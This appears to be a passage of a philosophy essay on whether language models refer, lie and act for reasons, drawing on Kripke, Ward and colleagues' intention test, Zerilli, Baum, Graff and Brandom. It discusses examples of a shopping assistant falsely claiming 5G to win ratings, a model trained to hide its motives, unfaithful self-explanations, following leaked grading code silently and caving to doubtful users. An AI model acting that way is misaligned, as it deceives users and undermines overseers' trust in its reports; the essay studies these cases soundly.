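In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names in their output refer anyway. The argument follows Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to that person. Koch imagines Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but when she repeats it she is still talking about him, which is why her statement is false.

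Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Without this requirement, a person who heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to a pet aardvark would still be referring to the emperor. Koch argues that the intention matters because it keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, and that anything else with this effect would suffice. Training has this effect because it adjusts a model to use words as they occur in its training text. The name then keeps its reference as long as nothing changes how the model uses it.

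Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the problem of shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a model's training text mixes them together. In the birthday example, the user's prompt helps settle whom the name refers to. The researchers who asked about Kalai meant a particular person, and Koch accepts that a chatbot can take a name's reference from a user's message.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the library view. They argue that a community could use English sentences with wildly different meanings but the same statistics. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so its output can't be sensitive to meaning. But this argument would also imply that photocopies don't keep the meaning of their originals, since a photocopier would make identical marks from the two communities' pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that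 photocopies do keep that meaning. They would reply that a photocopier preserves the author's text, whereas a model recombines it. That difference affects how much meaning survives, but it doesn't show that the machine has to understand the meaning.

Koch's argument covers what words refer to, not what a speaker means by them, but a sentence can be false based on what its words refer to. "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" can be about Kalai, and false, without any intention behind it, though a lie requires more than a false sentence.

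### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal definition of intention that researchers can apply to behaviour. It uses causal models that include an agent's decisions and goals, and it ties an intention to the agent's reason for choosing as it did. In a simplified form, with two possible actions a and b, the agent chooses a in order to bring about an outcome O if:

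1. Action a serves the agent's goals better than b does.
2. If O were guaranteed to happen anyway, b would serve them at least as well as a.
3. O includes nothing that the second condition doesn't need.

Suppose a shopping assistant's only goal is a high rating, and it falsely tells a customer that a phone supports 5G. Customers give an average rating of 4.5 when they believe a phone has 5G and 2 when they don't. The expected rating is therefore 4.5 for the false claim and 2 for an honest answer.

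We can test whether the assistant meant to create a false belief by guaranteeing that belief some other way. Here, a misprinted label on the box has already convinced the customer, and nothing the assistant writes will change that. An honest answer is now worth 4.5, the same as the false one. The assistant no longer needs the false claim, so creating the belief was its reason for making it.

A second assistant makes the same claim in the same words, but its rating comes from software that rewards cheerful sentences. "Yes, it has 5G!" scores 4.5 and "Sorry, it doesn't" scores 2, whatever the customer believes. The assistant would therefore still make the false claim even if the customer's belief were guaranteed. It intends to get the rating, and the customer's false belief is a side effect, so its claim is closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to a lie.

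Ward and colleagues also use their definition to infer language models' intentions from behaviour. Nobody knows what a language model's goals are, if it has any, so a researcher has to look for changes in what it does. For example, the prompt could state that the customer is already certain the phone has 5G and will stay certain. If the model then makes the false claim less often, that is some evidence that it had been trying to create the belief. A model that gains nothing by honesty might keep making the claim out of something like habit, so it would help to add a small penalty for false statements. The researcher would also need a control, such as an irrelevant remark of similar length about the weather, because any added sentence can change the model's output.

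Passing such a test shows that behaviour depends on an outcome the way a means depends on an end. A thermostat might pass too, since it switches on the heating to warm the room and would leave it off if the room were going to be warm anyway. Interpretationists can reply that attributing beliefs and desires adds little to the simple mechanical explanation of a thermostat, but much more to an explanation of a language model. Those who think that intentions require a particular kind of inner state will want to examine the model's internal states.

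### What would show that a false statement was intended?

Researchers have found signals of truth and uncertainty in models' activations. Interpretationists don't need these signals, since on their theory a belief requires no particular inner state, but the signals can still improve the evidence. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the only evidence of what the model believed was another of its answers. A signal in the activations while the model writes to the customer would be a more direct measure.

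To count as part of a belief, the signal would have to affect what the model wrote in several different tasks, which a probe alone can't show. It would also have to depend on whether the statement is true, not just on whether a name is familiar. In the birthday example, an active "unknown" feature would suggest that the model had no information about Kalai. That would be evidence against a lie, because a liar has to believe the statement is false, not just lack a view about it.

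Evidence of a lie would have to cover both the belief and the intention. The shop is a good setting for testing both. When the product lacks 5G, the assistant's prompt says so, and a multiple-choice question can show whether the model registered that fact. Liang and colleagues varied the information the assistant had. A further experiment could vary what the customer already believed, and test whether the false claims became rarer when they could no longer mislead the customer. If they did, and if a signal that the claim was false was active as the model wrote it and affected its choice of words, "lie" would be a fair description. If the claims continued at the same rate, the training would be enough to explain them. The developers rewarded customer satisfaction and false promises increased it, so the model could have learned to make such promises without either the developers or the model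 intending anyone to believe something false.

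## Do explainability methods reveal a model's reasons?

A reason explanation cites the facts, or supposed facts, that an agent saw as favouring an action and acted on. People often talk about explainability methods as if they supplied such explanations, for instance when a developer says that a model refused a loan "because the income was too low". Philosophers disagree about whether "because" can mean the same thing here as it would if a bank manager had refused the loan. They have argued mostly about classifiers, and some of the arguments change for generative models.

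### Causes and reasons

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who misses a lecture after oversleeping. Oversleeping explains the absence, but it was not the person's reason for staying away. If the same person later sees a doctor about constantly oversleeping, the oversleeping is a reason for which they go, because they think it counts in favour of going.

The gap in DeepSeek-V3's training data resembles the oversleeping. It helps explain why the model got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong, but it is not a reason to answer "03-07". The instruction to reply in the form DD-MM is a better candidate for a reason, because it presumably caused the model to write digits and also justifies writing them. The dispute is over whether a model can write digits for that reason.

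Reasons can also be mistaken. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard distinction between normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are the considerations an agent relies on. Someone may eat spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron, and that is still their motivating reason. An explanation of a false statement could likewise correctly identify the speaker's reason even if that reason was a bad one.

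### Explaining decisions by beliefs and goals

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people should usually accept the same kind of explanation from a machine as from a human official. For example, a council might ban tall buildings because it wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban would do so. Learning this would be far more useful to residents than scans of the councillors' brains during the vote, which they could in principle demand.

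Zerilli requires an explanation in terms of a system's beliefs to be short and to let people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. The explanation doesn't have to describe the network's workings, because Zerilli ascribes beliefs in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance.

Suppose a network rates prisoners who are up for parole, and its only rule is that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Anyone who knows this "belief" and the network's goal of assigning risk scores can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. If the network instead treated Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of danger, knowing that would be enough for a prisoner to challenge the decision.

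Zerilli's clearest case is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that LIME exposed. Expressed as a reason, the classifier's rule becomes "I believe that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf." The explanation is good because it lets us see that the reason is bad.

Sometimes we can identify a model's reason but can't tell whether it is a good one. A medical system might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Asthma probably doesn't help patients recover, but doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which could explain the association. Zerilli accepts that judging such a reason takes knowledge from outside the system, and that even a full account of the network may not supply it.

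Zerilli limits the argument to classifiers and similar systems, and two of its assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. One is that the system's goal is obvious. If a chatbot's prompt states that a phone lacks 5G, we can't predict what the chatbot will tell a customer unless we know whether its training favoured accuracy or sales. The other is that the system acts in good faith. Zerilli thinks classifiers are too simple to have deceptive motives, but Anthropic has trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to hide its motives.

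An explanation can also meet Zerilli's standard while misdescribing the mechanism. Anyone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would still predict its correct sums. For false output, the predictions that matter are those about the model's mistakes. The same person would probably do worse at these, because the model's actual method should produce different errors from those of a child who forgets to carry.

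### Reasons that help to settle a disagreement

Baum and colleagues want reason explanations so that a person who acts on a machine's advice can take responsibility for the result. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert puts April, a Black woman, among his top three applicants, but his company's software leaves her out. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether the software is biased or its output reflects something he missed, such as a tendency for people with April's qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Once he knows the software's reason, he can weigh it against his own and answer for his decision.

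They prefer reasons to counterfactuals here. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software reports that it would have recommended April without the bribe. The bribe might count against April as a sign of poor character, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. Herbert could accept one of these judgements and reject the other, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which one the software made.

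Baum and colleagues define motivating reasons by their function so that the idea can apply to machines. Information in the input is a system's reason if it plays the right role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. The features that LIME highlights could be a starting point for finding these reasons. *Justifiability and AI* agrees that effective explanations should supply motivating reasons, but dismisses approximations like LIME as "fool's gold" because they don't let users see what is happening inside the model.

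Baum and colleagues say that a reason explanation should cite information that contributed to the output, not a confabulation. But if a network contains no reasoning process, they would let an outsider construct reasons by interpreting its behaviour. It isn't obvious how those reasons would differ from a confabulation that happens to fit that behaviour.

They think this can work because networks respond to their inputs systematically rather than randomly. That is only partly true of the birthday, because the format was consistent but the date was random. So on their account, the instruction "DD-MM" could be the model's reason for using digits, but it could have no reason for choosing July.

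*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends explaining outputs by a system's own reasons. Its argument starts from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well. That premise supports such explanations least where the system fails, as it did in the birthday example.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses "reason" in a different sense. Its method computes how strongly each neuron "speaks for" a proposition. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a neuron might speak with strength 2.36 for the proposition that the image shows a 3. In a language model, a group of five neurons might speak most strongly for the proposition that the prompt has a positive tone. A neuron's activity is then something like evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire, which leaves open whether the model writes anything for a reason.

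### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the position held by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main theories of what makes something an agent's reason, and Graff argues that neither applies to black-box models.

On one theory, an agent's reasons are the states that cause it to act or dispose it to act. Not every such cause counts as a reason, as the missed lecture shows, because the agent must also take the consideration to favour the action. That is a normative attitude, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's causal states could amount to one. For example, snow raises the wolf classifier's score for "wolf", but that alone doesn't show that the network treats snow as a good reason for the label.

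According to the rival, interpretive theory, to give someone's reason is to show their decision in a positive light from their own point of view. The explainer must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the agent thought this consideration mattered, and must assume that the agent has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. If we ask why snow should matter to the classifier, the only answer is that its training pictures of wolves usually had snow in them.

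Graff concludes that other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, fit these methods better. Talking about a model's reasons could also give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much.

### Does the objection carry over to chatbots?

A chatbot asked whether snow is a good reason to call an animal a wolf can answer no and explain why. This answer is a normative judgement, at least in form, but to count as part of the model's reasons it would have to affect how the model uses the same consideration elsewhere. The experiments with planted hints suggest how a model's stated judgement could fail to do this. If a model's output describes leaked grading code as a bad basis for an answer, but the model follows the code anyway without mentioning it, the code is a cause of its answer but a poor candidate for its reason.

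A researcher could test whether the misprinted library article's influence depends on how good a reason it is for the answer by adding a warning to the prompt that the newspaper often misprints dates. The influence would depend on this if the warning led the model to tell the user to check the month with the council, while an irrelevant remark about the newspaper's layout made no difference.

Graff could reply that this is just another disposition, and that a satnav also stops using a road when someone reports it closed. On Baum and colleagues' functional account, having such a disposition may be enough to count as treating something as a reason. Experiments can show whether a model has the disposition, but they can't settle whether that is enough.

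A chatbot will readily say that it wants to be accurate and helpful, but this is weak evidence that it meets the demand for recognisable concerns until those concerns show up in its behaviour. Models' accounts of their own answers often leave out what changed the answer, and instructions can make the same model present itself as a cautious librarian or a pushy salesman. If DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday in order to be helpful, it should guess less often when the user explains that a wrong date would ruin a surprise party. If it guesses just as often, helpfulness does not explain much about why it gave the date.

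In the 2026 dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff draws on Wittgenstein to argue that AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life". Such experiments would not settle this argument. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the idea is that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and that AI systems do not fully belong to it. Stating someone's birthday is hardly a moral choice, but a speaker can be held responsible for a factual claim too.

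### Answering for a claim

The philosopher Robert Brandom bases his account of reasons on that responsibility. Muhammad explains the account and applies it to a chatbot in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In this account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people keep track of each speaker's commitments. Speakers are also committed to what follows from their claims, whether or not they notice it. What follows depends on what else they accept. For example, "It's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't.

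A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Speakers can lose their entitlement when a claim conflicts with another of their commitments, and they must then withdraw or revise a claim. A reason is a further claim that gives a speaker entitlement to a claim or helps to defend that entitlement.

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then had it reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It used those terms but reached the same conclusion. Finally, Muhammad told it to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and wrote that severe, widespread harm would weaken its case against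 a ban, but it never wrote that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how to revise a view than at revising its own.

This is one conversation, and the model may have hedged in the last step because nobody had produced the studies. A careful person asked to reason from an assumed finding would also answer with "if". Muhammad argues that the hedging let the model avoid the new commitment, but declining to accept an unsupported claim is not a failure to respond to reasons.

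The birthday would make a better test because it has a checkable answer. The prompt asked for a date only "if you know", so by answering "03-07" the model would commit itself both to the date and to knowing it. To meet Brandom's standard, it would have to do several things:

- accept what follows from the date, for example that Kalai's birthday is not in autumn
- offer grounds when asked how it knows, or admit that it has none and stop asserting the date
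- withdraw the date when the user produces good evidence for another, and correct anything that depended on it, such as a reminder set for July
- keep to a correct answer, such as Einstein's birthday, when the user objects without giving evidence

Without the last requirement, a model could pass by apologising whenever a user sounded doubtful. Gao and colleagues' experiments on compliance showed that models sometimes abandon correct answers just because a user sounds doubtful.

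People who give a reason often try to act in line with it afterwards. A generative model's stated reason can also affect what it does next, because the reason becomes part of its input, and this gives generative models an advantage over classifiers here. A researcher could have a model write "I give dates only when I am sure of them" and check whether it then declines more questions about obscure people.

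It is less clear who would hold the commitments. Muhammad, like users generally, treats the replies in a conversation as coming from one speaker. If that speaker is DeepSeek-V3 itself, it has committed itself to three incompatible birthdays. If each conversation has its own speaker, no speaker contradicts itself, but a correction in one conversation may not reach the others, and no one can be held responsible for the date after the conversation ends.

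Muhammad therefore wants responsibility to stay with people and institutions. If a council's chatbot tells residents that the library will close in May, the council has to take the statement back.

### What each view implies for false output

If Graff is right, a model's false statements have causes but no reasons. This matters little to developers, who can still discover that a classifier relies on snow and call snow an unreliable cue. It matters more to users, who may ask a chatbot "why did you say that?" and expect to learn what it thought supported the claim, when on Graff's view it had no such reason.

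Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people affected by an automated decision ask why it is right as well as how it came about. A causal explanation does not directly answer why it is right. A false statement has no sound justification, and a source that contradicts it is more useful than an explanation of the model.

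If Zerilli's approach extends to chatbots, an explanation can also cite a reason, and readers can judge whether it is a good one. The entries below are possible explanations, not established ones:

| What needs explaining | Possible cause | Possible reason, and its quality |
|---|---|---|
| "In May", from the misprinted article | The month printed in the article | "The article says May": good, though the answer is false |
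| The added "£240,000" | Training on summaries with unsupported figures | "Reports of repairs give a cost": bad |
| A date for Kalai instead of "I don't know" | Training that rewarded guessing | "A wrong guess costs nothing": good in an exam, bad for the user |
| 3 July instead of 15 June | The random draw | None |

By Zerilli's own standard, a reason is worth citing only if it predicts new outputs. The reason given for the £240,000 would meet that standard only if the model also tended to add costs to summaries of other articles about repairs. Readers would then know to check the figures in that model's summaries.

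The last row stays empty even on Zerilli's view. People sometimes lack a reason for a specific choice too. Someone asked by a magician to pick a card has a reason to pick one, but may have no reason to pick the six of clubs.
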